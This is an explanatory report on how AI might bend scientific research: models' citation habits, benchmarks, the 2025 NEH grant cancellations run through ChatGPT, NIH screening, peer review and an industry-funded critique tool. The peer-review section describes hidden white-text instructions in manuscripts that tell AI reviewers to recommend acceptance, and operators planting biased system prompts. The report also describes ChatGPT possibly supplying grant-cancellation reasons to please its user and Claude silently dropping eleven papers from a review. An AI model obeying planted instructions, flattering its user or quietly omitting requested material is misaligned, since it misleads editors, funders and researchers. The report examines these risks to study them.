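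In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the citations chosen by AI models with those chosen by human authors. They took 1,746 conference papers on language processing, removed sentences that contained citations, and had six models fill the gaps from the surrounding text. The models chose papers that were older than the human authors' choices and 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited.

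The models were also less critical of other research than human authors were. About 19% of the human authors' sentences criticised a cited work or contrasted it with the author's own, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' sentences. When an author had been critical, the model wrote a supportive sentence instead in 12% to 31% of cases, depending on the model. The reverse was much rarer. However, human authors often cite people close to them in the network of co-authors, while the models chose people farther away, which may broaden science.

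Models also agree on which papers to cite for reasons other than fame. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers and let them cite at most ten. The sets came from 120 real papers on a single machine-learning technique, with invented author names and no citation counts. If the models had chosen at random, the 12 papers chosen most often would have received 15.6% of the citations. They actually received between 23% and 30%, depending on the model.

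Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic largely favoured the same papers, and even the best mixture of models left 55% of the excess concentration. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference, although they completed only 53 tasks and one person did 41 of them. If the result holds for other topics, a scientist who checks one company's assistant against another's gets a much less independent second opinion than it seems.

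However, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that scientists who used language models to draft papers cited more varied work, including books and newer, less-cited documents. This may be because scientists can reject a model's suggestions, and because many assistants now search for papers rather than recalling them. Longer reference lists may also leave more room for obscure papers. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the average number of references in a health sciences paper rose by about 0.9 a year before 2023 and 2.6 a year afterwards.

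AI tools that search the literature have gaps too. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, 2026) describes a test of five AI tools against a published review of 102 articles on a weather pattern. The test led to advice to check whether the results leave out older articles or some publishers' journals. The models that Liu and colleagues tested instead tended to cite papers that were too old. Whether AI shifts a field toward older or newer papers may therefore depend on which tool the field uses.

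### Two literature reviews by the same model

In a small experiment for *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues collected 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable. Two researchers agreed on the 31 most relevant, and Anthropic's model Claude picked its own 31. Only six papers were on both lists, compared with the three or four expected from random picks.

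Claude then wrote a review from each list, using the same prompt for both. The review based on its own list was mainstream and politically neutral, and treated the transition largely as a technical matter. The one based on the researchers' list was critical and focused on political power and the legacy of colonial trade, though nobody had asked for either approach.

The researchers' list is a subjective standard. The two agreed only moderately when they first rated the papers, and they valued originality, which probably favoured critical work. This was also only one comparison, on one topic. But a reader who saw only one of the reviews would have had little reason to suspect that the same topic could be reviewed so differently.

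In the review based on the researchers' list, Claude left out eleven of the 31 papers, and one researcher spent eight hours finding the gaps and putting the papers back. Lahlou also deliberately didn't tell the others about a relevant theory outside the mainstream, to see whether the search would find it, and it didn't. Lahlou and colleagues call this the "bias of ignorance", because a researcher can't judge the relevance of a paper that never appears.

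### Benchmarks

AI could also change which topics scientists study by being more useful in some fields than in others. A benchmark is a standard set of problems used to test and compare AI models. In *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, Spelda and Stritecky (2026) argue that public benchmarks influence where AI helps science most, because models improve disproportionately in the areas that benchmarks cover. A field with a good benchmark gets better AI assistance, which makes the field more attractive to work in. The University of Chicago's summary similarly attributes the clustering of AI papers to scientists moving to data-rich areas where AI can make measurable progress on benchmarks.

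Spelda and Stritecky argue that people who vet problems for a benchmark should consider where each problem will push AI, as well as whether it is valid. To keep benchmarks diverse, they recommend making sure that models' scores on a benchmark are hard to predict from their scores on existing tests. If a model's score on one set of chemistry problems predicts its score on another, the second set mostly rewards progress that developers were already working towards. This advice makes sense only alongside the validity check, because scores on badly written problems are also hard to predict.

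This argument is theoretical, and comparing fields that gained a benchmark with similar fields that did not would help test it. If it is right, a benchmark would be a cheap way to steer research on purpose. A chemical company could pay for an excellent set of problems on the genetics of a disease and for none on exposure to its product. AI developers would then work to improve their models on the genetics problems. Every problem would be valid and public, but the company's purpose would be hidden. Like the tobacco industry's "safe" research, the benchmark could be good science and still serve its sponsor.

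### How steering could hide in drift

Applicants and reviewers see too few proposals to notice the shift in grants, a difference of four or five percentile points. To detect it, Qian and colleagues needed the records of two agencies and a way to estimate AI use. An operator who deliberately caused a shift of the same size would be no easier to catch by reading proposals.

General measures of diversity would not detect the suppression of a single topic either. Suppose a topic makes up 1% of health papers, and its share halves as its researchers scatter to other subjects. Even if papers on the same topic are 0.1 closer to each other than other papers are, the average distance across health sciences would change by less than 0.00001, about a three-hundredth of the drop that the health data cannot rule out. The measure that Hao and colleagues used depends on the paper farthest from the centre,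 so losing a topic nearer the middle might not affect it.

If an AI company told its assistant to play down research on a product's harms, counting papers on the topic would reveal the decline, but unintended drift could also explain it. Early research on a product's harms is often little cited, short of data and critical of established work, and the evidence on citations and data suggests that AI already tends to favour other kinds of research. The company could therefore truthfully reply that models neglect such work even without instructions to do so. Critics would have to show that the topic had shrunk more than others that were equally obscure and short of data.

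A company might not need to instruct a model to avoid an inconvenient topic. Developers train many versions of a model, and the versions will differ by chance in how readily they bring up a given topic. A company could test several and release the one that mentioned the inconvenient topic least, which would be industrial selection applied to models instead of scientists. An investigator would find no hidden prompt or special training, and the company could defend its choice of version on other grounds.

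## Can AI screening of grants and papers shut down a line of inquiry?

Screening means using software to sort grants or papers before, or instead of, expert judgement. In April 2025, US officials cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants, worth over $100 million, after running 1,162 grant descriptions through ChatGPT. They would probably have cancelled nearly all of the grants anyway, and ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons. Screening new proposals could suppress a topic much less noticeably, because funders already reject many of them.

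### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Its awards normally go through panels of outside experts, then staff, then a council of private citizens, and finally the agency's chair. It almost never takes an award back. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about twenty years at the agency, could recall only "a couple" of cases, in which the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

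In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) then rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with these subjects. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending, met the NEH's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government or assessed humanities research.

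What they did came out later in a lawsuit by scholarly associations and authors, and the federal judge Colleen McMahon described it in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026). Before the first meeting, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". A plaintiffs' brief, the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), points out that the list of search terms did not include "white" or "heterosexual". Fox claimed to have later discarded the list, but McMahon counted keyword searches among the methods used to select grants.

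Fox used ChatGPT to review the grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted each short description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

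A question containing the words "at all" sets a very low bar, since most humanities projects concern some group of people and their culture. ChatGPT answered yes to all of these:

| Project | Reason ChatGPT gave |
|---|---|
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | Celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
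| A complete edition of surviving inscribed laws from ancient Rome | Contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| A whaling museum's pavilion for a whale skeleton | Creates an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| A history of how the plastics industry got cities to change building and waste rules | Highlights the industry's influence on city officials |
| A documentary on the 1873 Colfax massacre of Black Americans | Explores an event that affected Black civil rights |

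The plastics project, a study of corporate influence, lost its grant without any intervention from the plastics industry.

Fox agreed with ChatGPT's answer about the documentary, and explained under questioning that the project was "focused on a singular race". McMahon found hundreds of cases in which ChatGPT had answered yes solely because a project involved a particular race, gender or other legally protected trait. A better model would not have helped in these cases, because the person using it wanted that result.

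McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox was looking for reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. This is plausible, but the wording of the question could explain the same answers. An easy check would have been to give ChatGPT a stricter definition and see how many answers changed. The examples in the table are among the most absurd that the plaintiffs and the judge could find, so they are little help in estimating how often ChatGPT was wrong.

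### Did ChatGPT decide which grants ended?

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to make a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. He and Cavanaugh then turned to the 400 or so remaining grants from the Biden years, which they presumed wasteful unless they fit the new administration's priorities. In the end, they put about 1,477 grants on their cancellation lists and spared about 40.

These figures imply that about 420 of the roughly 460 grants without a DEI label were cancelled too. That is about 91%, compared with all of the labelled grants, so a "no" from ChatGPT would rarely have saved a grant.

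The label may still have mattered in the negotiations. On 1 April the agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, asked Fox to spare projects where the stated reason showed no connection with DEI. McDonald did not know the reasons came from ChatGPT, and later testified that he did not think AI was appropriate for choosing grants to cancel. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, so a project with that label was excluded from discussion even when McDonald thought the label was wrong.

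The list of grants to keep consisted largely of archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein, and also included work on Victorian poets and a German philosopher. McMahon found that the government appeared to have cancelled every grant relating to Indigenous Americans. At this agency, the cancellations came close to shutting down that line of inquiry, although scholars could still look for money elsewhere.

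### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's orders and cutting spending, and that it has no duty to subsidise every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that Congress may limit what a programme funds and that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But the agency had already awarded these grants, and officials cancelled them for reasons Congress had never adopted. Congress had told the agency to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities.

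The government also suggested that any classification of the grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT. Fox had called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

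On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The order permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. On 30 June, Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026) reported that the NEH was offering to restore the grants.

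The timeline in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* lists only one appeal, which the scholarly associations themselves brought in August 2025. They challenged an earlier decision that they had no standing to sue over closed programmes and staff cuts. That dispute may matter more for future research than the cancelled grants, because a programme pays for new projects every year and a restored grant pays for only one.

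Restoring a grant also does not restore the lost time. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, was to spend May 2025 to April 2026 writing a book about a 1962 temple theft and the international trade in antiquities. That period ended a week before the ruling.

### The NIH's text analysis tool

The NIH adopted a less drastic form of screening. In August 2025 its director, Jay Bhattacharya, ordered a review of all the agency's grants and said there was no list of "banned words". Staff later received guidance, obtained by the news outlet NOTUS, to begin the review with a "computational text analysis tool". The tool scans for terms that may be associated with "misalignment with the administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’*.

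Under the guidance, staff must review new and existing grants, except those involved in a lawsuit. If the tool flags a project, they must evaluate it by hand, and the project gets no new money until they resolve every problem. They can renegotiate the project with the scientist, but must end the award if the project remains fully out of line with the agency's priorities.

The guidance lists "health equity" and "structural racism" as terms to replace with well-defined concepts that scientists can measure. A project on health equity might instead study how to reduce a specific health disparity. Staff are responsible for renegotiating the substance of the work, "not just 'changing words'". If a project's whole premise depends on a disfavoured term, renegotiation may not be possible.

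Asking scientists to define and measure their variables is reasonable and probably improves some projects. Another rule affects the research agenda more directly. The NIH will treat research on health disparities as a priority only if healthcare or biomedical science directly influences the area being studied, and its guidance lists poverty, employment and immigration as examples of areas that don't qualify. Scientists could still study why one group has more heart disease than another, but they would have difficulty getting money to test whether low wages are the reason. In the 1950s, the sugar industry set a similar limit by supporting research on tooth decay as long as the remedy was not to eat less sugar. Unlike the industry, the NIH answers to an elected government and put its limit into official guidance.

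One of the NIH's own institutes maintains the tool, but the health department's spokesperson, Andrew Nixon, did not answer questions about who developed it, which terms it flags or whether it uses AI. He said that the tool "was developed to uphold gold-standard scientific rigor" and that research would continue uninterrupted during the review.

The tool may simply search for words on a list. It would then be cruder than a language model but easier to audit, because anyone with the list could work out exactly which grants it would flag. A word search misses a project on poverty that uses different words, and flags one that mentions structural racism only to dispute its importance. A language model might handle both cases better, but it can give different answers to the same question, and its operator may be unable to explain them, as Fox was.

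The required manual evaluation is a safeguard that Fox's method lacked, but its value depends on how much time and freedom staff have to disagree with the tool. One NIH employee told NOTUS about a colleague who had spent hours going through the process with a scientist. If clearing a flagged grant takes hours and clearing an unflagged one takes minutes, staff will have a reason to prefer proposals the tool doesn't flag, even if they think its flags are nonsense.

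### AI in peer review

AI has entered peer review mostly through individual reviewers rather than by official order. More than a quarter of the scientists in the ChatGPT sample had used it to assess manuscripts, but that does not show how many reviews AI wrote, since some may have been checking their own drafts or asking for help with a single paragraph.

In a physics study from July 2026, AI evaluators favoured research proposals that AI had written. If funders relied on such evaluators, applicants who wrote their own proposals would be at a disadvantage and would have good reason to stop. This preference could affect the topics of proposals as well as their style. Qian and colleagues found that grant proposals with more language-model text tend to resemble recently funded work, so an evaluator that preferred AI-written proposals might also favour familiar research, even if no one intended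 it.

When models cite papers, they favour well-known ones and criticise them less than people do. These habits could have a similar effect if they carried over to reviewing, because a model would then be hard on a paper arguing that a well-cited result is wrong. They may not carry over, though, since reviewing is a different task and a journal can instruct a model to look for flaws.

Models from different companies tend to favour the same papers, so agreement between two reviewers is also much weaker evidence if both relied on AI, which the editor may not know.

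Some authors have hidden text in their manuscripts, for example in white on a white background, that instructs AI reviewers to recommend acceptance. This works only if a reviewer gives the file to a model that follows the instruction. It usually benefits a single paper, and anyone who selects the text can find it. Whoever runs a reviewing tool could hide an instruction more effectively in the system prompt, such as one to demand stronger evidence from papers on a particular subject.

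Such an instruction would be hard to detect from the reviews, because almost every paper has flaws. The model might list five real flaws in a study of a chemical's harms and only two in an equally flawed study of something else.

### What AI adds to older gatekeeping

Scientists have always had to get past gatekeepers, some of them prejudiced. AI most obviously adds speed, but in the humanities case it added less than it seems to have. One person spending five minutes on each of the 1,162 descriptions would have finished in about 97 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Reading the full applications at two hours each would have taken 58 weeks. Most of the time saved therefore came from using short descriptions instead of full applications, which officials can do without AI.

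Speed made it harder for anyone to object. The cancellations were finished 22 days after the first meeting. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE liked to act quickly so that government employees could not drag their feet, and Fox told McDonald of "pressure from the top" that Cavanaugh later admitted did not exist. A slower process gives staff time to notice mistakes, such as the inclusion of a whale skeleton project in a list of DEI projects.

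A larger change is that one criterion can apply everywhere. Suppose half of all funders are prejudiced against some topic. If their prejudices are independent, a scientist who applies to four funders will meet prejudice at all four only about 6% of the time. If all four use the same AI screen, and it has a 50% chance of disfavouring the topic, that figure rises to 50%. The average funder is no more prejudiced than before, but the scientist can no longer get around the prejudice by applying elsewhere.

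Older forms of gatekeeping could also be uniform. A single government agency dominates some fields, as the National Institute of Dental Research dominated research on tooth decay. AI makes the same uniformity possible among funders and journals that are formally independent and may not realise they have bought the same product.

AI also makes it easier to deny responsibility. Fox sent out the termination notices under McDonald's typed name. McDonald claimed to have been "the final decider", but could not explain why some grants were kept and others cut. The government blamed ChatGPT. The list came from one question and a set of staff ratings, but the short written reason beside each grant made it look like the result of more than a thousand separate judgements.

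McMahon rejected these excuses, but only after ordering the government to produce the documents that revealed how officials had chosen the grants. The ruling also rests on limits that apply to the government, so a private foundation that asked ChatGPT the same question would not have violated the First Amendment and would seldom have to explain its decision.

### Topics that nobody proposes

Screening can deter research before it is proposed, because researchers may avoid topics they expect to be rejected. The humanities case gave them good reason to be careful. Some grants required recipients to take leave from their jobs, and Benjamin Holtzman, a historian writing about resistance to white supremacist organising, was barred from teaching during his leave. When the grant ended early, he had no other source of income. A colleague choosing between two equally interesting books might well pick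 the one less likely to be flagged.

Secrecy probably makes people avoid more than they need to. Applicants can work around forbidden words if they know them, but if they have to guess, they will stay away from anything that seems close. Fox made this worse by sending notices that cited the president's agenda and the agency's changing priorities without explaining why each grant had been chosen. A scholar of Roman law could not tell whether the problem was Rome, law or the date of the award.

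Scientists avoiding a topic because of the screen could easily do more damage than the screen's own rejections. Suppose scientists would normally submit 100 proposals on a topic. If a third are never submitted and the screen rejects 10% of the rest, the topic loses about 40 proposals, but the funder's records show only seven rejections by the screen. An investigator who examined those records would conclude that the screen had a minor effect.

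There is little direct evidence of how much scientists avoid topics because of AI screening. McMahon listed a "chilling effect" on scholars among the harms of the cancellations, but this is a legal finding, not a count of abandoned projects. The NIH guidance shows that officials expected scientists to change their projects, but not how many did so or withdrew.

Measuring avoidance would require proposals, both funded and rejected, from before and after a screen began. Counting words would not be enough, because if "health equity" disappeared from NIH proposals, some scientists would have dropped the subject and others only the phrase. Researchers would need to compare the research questions in the proposals, and preferably interview people who had stopped applying. Even then, they would struggle to separate fear of the screen from fear of the policy behind it. Trump's orders were public and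 would have discouraged some applicants even if officials had done all the sorting by hand.

### Open and covert screening

The humanities cancellations were only partly covert steering. The orders behind them were public, every recipient received a notice, and DOGE boasted on social media in May 2025 that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". But officials hid the method, even from the acting head of the agency. The case at least partly meets the other two tests set out earlier. The criteria conflicted with the purposes Congress had given the agency, and the notices offered no ordinary way to appeal, although the courts eventually provided one.

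The NIH is more open about its review criteria and lets scientists negotiate, but it keeps the list of terms secret. Individual reviewers often hide their use of AI, but they usually use it to save time rather than to serve an interest, so any effect on which topics get studied would be unintended drift.

A covert version would look quite different from the humanities case. Cancelling awarded grants is about the most conspicuous way to suppress research, because it almost never happens and the people affected know what they have lost, whereas rejecting proposals is routine. If a funder normally supports 20% of proposals and a hidden screen reduces this to 10% for one topic, an applicant's chance of rejection rises from 80% to 90%, a change no individual could notice.

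Scientists working on the topic would learn little by comparing their funding results. If ten of them applied, the chance that none got funded would be 35% with the screen, but still 11% without it. As in the trial outlined earlier, detecting the difference reliably would take about 200 proposals in each group, and a small field might need many years to produce that many.

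## Can AI produce doubt and distraction in bulk?

Besides screening research out of a field, a company can surround an unwelcome finding with criticism or with studies of other causes until few readers notice it. The tobacco industry needed scientists, lawyers and publicists for this, but a language model can now write a plausible critique in minutes. Thousands of formulaic health papers have appeared since 2022, many probably written with AI, but nobody has shown that a company commissioned them in order to create doubt. The clearest case of an industry paying for AI that could create doubt is a tool for criticising individual studies.

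### An AI reviewer with chemical industry funding

Tony Cox, a risk analyst and former Trump adviser, built the tool to check claims in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Epidemiologists often have to judge whether a substance causes illness when they cannot run an experiment. Cox (2023) discloses in *An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning* that the American Chemistry Council, the trade association of US chemical makers, gave his firm seed funding for the work in 2022 and 2023.

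The user first divides a paper into six parts, from abstract to discussion. A script written in advance then sends ChatGPT a series of prompts. Each has gaps, which the script fills with text from the paper or with ChatGPT's earlier answers. The review goes roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT lists every claim that an exposure causes a health effect. If it finds none, the review may end here.
2. It lists the assumptions behind the study's design, and says how researchers could test each one and whether these researchers did.
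3. It does the same for the statistical methods.
4. It goes through the discussion, adding caveats and suggesting more cautious wording.
5. It uses those suggestions to "skeptically" assess the abstract.
6. It puts its main recommendations in a table and a short summary.

Cox tried this on a study of 68.5 million older Americans, which concluded that fine particles in the air raise the risk of death even at levels that US standards allow. The study estimated that a stricter standard would save about 143,000 lives in a decade. Without the script, Cox got the answer from ChatGPT that there was strong evidence for the study's conclusions. With the script, the answer was that the case for a stricter standard was "based on potential biases, unverified assumptions, and key confounders". (A confounder is another factor, such as income, that could explain the link.) Cox used the same study and model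 both times, so the harsher answer came mainly from the prompts.

Some of the criticism is fair. The study, for example, had no measurements of individual exposure and had to estimate it. Cox considered most of the points sound, one wrong and another "so generic as to be almost useless", but did not evaluate the tool formally. Cox's project summary for the council, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a “Causal Research Assistant”*, reports that a trial with authors and reviewers at the journal Global Epidemiology ended early because too few took part.

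In 2025 The Guardian reported on Cox's emails, which the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, had obtained. Environmental Health News' *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt* summarises the article. The emails showed that Cox worked closely with industry, including Exxon and Chevron, and repeatedly used AI-generated "critical thinking" to challenge scientific consensus. Critics said the tool might automate an old tactic of casting doubt on the risks of pollution. Chris Frey, an associate dean of engineering at North Carolina State University, said science denialism often contains valid points but relies on "overemphasis or omission".

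Cox's defence, already set out in the 2023 paper, is that the script fixes the questions before anyone picks a study. Every study is then judged by the same standard, and people who dislike the standard can argue about it openly. The paper also prints many of the prompts and names the funder, which makes the tool much less covert than an assistant with a hidden system prompt.

### Is the tool even-handed?

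If the tool exists to improve science, it should criticise equally weak studies equally, whether or not they suit the chemical industry. Putting the same questions to every study can still produce uneven results, because a study that finds no harm may make no claim about what an exposure causes, and the review could then end at the first step. Cox based the questions on an article criticising a 2022 risk assessment by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and none of the prompts printed in the paper is for checking whether a study has understated a risk. Studies sometimes understate risks, for example by following too few people for too short a time.

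A fair test would have the tool review studies that found harm from a chemical, paired with studies of similar size and design that did not. Experts who did not know the funders or the conclusions would then check the tool's criticisms. The testers could also reverse a paper's conclusion, leave its methods unchanged and see whether the review changed.

A later version, AIA2, compares several papers at once. Cox (2025), in *An AI assistant for critically assessing and synthesizing clusters of journal articles*, ran it on four papers about formaldehyde and leukaemia that partly disagreed. Including papers from both sides was an improvement, but four are far too few to measure bias. The topic also matters to the sponsor, since the American Chemistry Council has called the EPA's earlier conclusions about formaldehyde and leukaemia problematic.

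Someone can mislead people even with an unbiased tool by choosing which studies to run it on. Suppose ten studies find a chemical harmful, ten do not, and each has five real flaws. A company that runs the tool only on the first ten can report 50 real flaws to a regulator, who hears of none in the other ten. This is selective sharing of criticisms rather than results. AIA2 is free to use, so a university or campaign group could run it on the other ten studies, but somebody would have to pay for the time.

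Running the tool on every study would not completely remove the sponsor's advantage. If a product stays on sale until somebody proves it harmful, a very high standard of proof helps its maker even when the standard applies equally to all studies. The tobacco companies' campaign to have relative risks of 2 or less disregarded would have worked this way. A test of even-handedness could therefore show that Cox's tool treats studies equally, but not how much proof a regulator should demand.

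### Formulaic papers on public health data

AI can also help produce new papers. The best-documented examples use the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a US government survey that interviews and examines around 10,000 people every two years. Its data are free to download, and standard software can load them straight into an analysis. According to *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, data from such a respected source can give a paper "instant credibility".

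Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition and found 341, in 147 journals. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI helped produce the papers, but the counts do not prove it for any given paper. The rise began before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so older kinds of automation must have contributed.

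Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, each proposing a different link or a variation on an earlier one. A result usually counts as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. When many teams search the same data, some will find such a result by luck. Suchak and colleagues corrected for this by treating the 28 papers as one search, and only 13 of the links remained significant.

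NHANES contains enough data to supply a very large number of these papers. Patel, Manrai and colleagues computed 115,056 correlations from it in *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*. If none of them reflected a real link, about 5,750 would still pass a significance test at the 5% level. An analyst can also choose which years to include. Ten consecutive surveys offer 55 unbroken runs of years, and a link that appears in most of them may well be missing from a few. Of 14 papers on one measure of inflammation, only four used all the available years. Two of the others examined the measure's link with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other using data from 2017 to 2020.

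The increase extends well beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, tracked papers based on 36 health data sources and found signs of mass production in the papers from nine of them. Papers based on these nine sources rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than the earlier trend predicted. Some of the extra papers are probably good, since more people can now analyse data well. But titles also became more alike. Among papers based on one US database of deaths and other health statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%.

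Spick and colleagues mainly suspect paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts and sell them to researchers who need publications. A mill has no stake in whether a paper helps or harms a chemical company, so any effect on the research agenda is unintended drift, but it could still resemble industrial distraction. The 28 depression papers link the condition to pesticides, cadmium and the long-lasting chemicals called PFAS, but also to bad teeth, weak muscles and a lack of vitamin C, so pollution appears to readers as one of many possible causes.

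Large numbers of weak papers can also discredit the data they use. Publishers have begun to discourage submissions based on open health datasets, and *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* (Maupin, Spick and Geifman, 2025) argues for safeguards on such data. But scientists with no company backing also rely on NHANES, one of these datasets, to study pollutants in people's blood. If journals become reluctant to publish this work, mass production will have suppressed some good research without anyone planning it. A company that wanted the same outcome would only have to produce more weak papers.

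Deliberate use of AI to dispute settled science is much less well documented. In March 2025, the journal Science of Climate Change published a paper disputing that human emissions are the main cause of global warming, with the chatbot Grok 3 listed as lead author. This is only one paper, and it disclosed its use of AI. A campaign could hide its use of AI, and its papers would be hard to identify by style. 王 (2026) reports in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* that researchers estimated that nearly 90% of biomedical papers published in December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. Detectors cannot distinguish a paper written by AI from one whose grammar AI corrected.

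### What would a campaign cost now?

AI lowers the cost of words and calculations far more than that of evidence and trust.

| What a campaign needs | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other causes or effects to study | Advice from specialists | Very cheap |
| Criticism of unwelcome studies | Days or weeks of an expert's time | Minutes, plus checking |
| Analysis of public data | Weeks of a statistician's time | Hours, plus checking |
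| New data from animals, patients or laboratories | Large budgets, often years | Mostly unchanged |
| Respected scientists willing to lend their names | Grants and long relationships | Mostly unchanged |
| Publication in journals | Fees, peer review and months of waiting | Easier to write for, but no quicker to review |
| Secrecy | Many people who know the purpose | Fewer people |

Suppose a company's product contributes to a disease, and the company wants 100 papers based on public data about the disease's other causes. If each paper takes a researcher four weeks, the company needs eight people for a year, or $800,000 at $100,000 each. Publication fees of $2,000 a paper bring the total to $1 million. If AI does the work and a researcher spends two days checking each paper, labour costs fall to $80,000. The fees stay the same, so the total falls by 72%, to $280,000. But if each paper also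 needs a $100,000 experiment, the total falls by less than 7%, from $11 million to $10.28 million.

These figures are invented, but they suggest that AI would cut costs most for distracting research that uses existing data. New experiments, such as the sugar industry's work on monkeys, would still be expensive. The figures also suggest that small sponsors would gain the most. A saving of $720,000 would hardly affect the plans of a company like Philip Morris International, but it might let a small trade association afford a campaign for the first time.

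Papers were already fairly cheap to buy in bulk before language models. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* cites estimates of more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill papers in 20 years and earnings of tens of millions of dollars a year. If the mills earned $40 million a year from 20,000 papers, each paper brought in about $2,000. Companies could have bought papers at such prices long ago, but a paper by unknown researchers in a minor journal does little to reassure a regulator or a judge. The Harvard nutritionists were useful to the sugar industry partly because of Harvard's reputation.

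Journals limit the speed of a campaign too. Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, told the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 in 2026 that a biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. A letter in *AI Slop Risks Future Discovery* (Issues in Science and Technology) points out that AI makes plausible claims easy to produce, while experiments, replication and peer review remain slow. Extra submissions slow review further. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) cites reports that manuscripts like those in Suchak's study have overwhelmed some journals.

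Criticism can avoid this bottleneck, because a company can send it straight to a regulator. American agencies generally have to answer significant objections to a proposed rule, and AI can produce far more objections than an agency's staff can comfortably answer. According to Cox's project summary, the tool is meant for "product stewardship and regulatory decision making", and a goal of AIA2 is to automate the analysis of groups of papers "ideally, entirely". If it succeeds, a trade association could respond to every new study of its members' products within a day.

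AI might also make a campaign harder to expose. Earlier campaigns left a trail of documents partly because many people took part in them. One employee with an AI assistant can now do much of the work that a committee, a law firm and a public relations agency used to do, without having to explain the purpose to anyone. The assistant's provider may keep a record of the conversations, but that record is unlikely to end up in an archive where historians could find it.

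### Cheaper rebuttals

Critics of industry can use the same technology. Topaz's team checked more than 125 million references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for works that do not exist, which nobody could have done by hand. Invented references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Topaz began the project after an AI tool added a fake reference to one of his own articles and he missed it despite checking.

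Other tools look for signs that papers were mass-produced. One flagged about 250,000 cancer studies (Lacsina, *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge*). Language models can also search papers for ties to industry. Scientific American has reported on an attempt by misinformation researcher John Cook and his colleagues to build a system that detects and debunks climate misinformation in real time. A sceptical reader could also run Cox's tool on the studies that a chemical company cites in its own defence.

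AI helps replication most where bulk papers are easiest to produce. Anyone can download NHANES data and have an AI agent do most of the work of rerunning a suspicious analysis on all the available years to see whether the result holds up. But an agent can't cheaply repeat a ten-year study of factory workers or an experiment on monkeys, so a sponsor that pays for new data still has an advantage over critics who can't afford to collect their own.

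Checking references on a large scale also produces false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged one genuine reference in every thousand, Topaz's team would have had about 125,000 of them to clear. The team used a language model for the first pass and people to verify the results, and reached 91% accuracy. A sponsor could exploit false alarms by publicising every flag on an unwelcome paper and ignoring flags on papers it likes.

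Even a correct rebuttal achieves little unless somebody acts on it. When Topaz's team checked, 98.4% of the papers with invented references had not been corrected or retracted, although an editor can usually confirm in minutes that a reference does not exist. Deciding whether a pollution study properly accounted for people's incomes takes much longer, and two competent experts may still disagree.

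## Could AI companies steer research on their own products?

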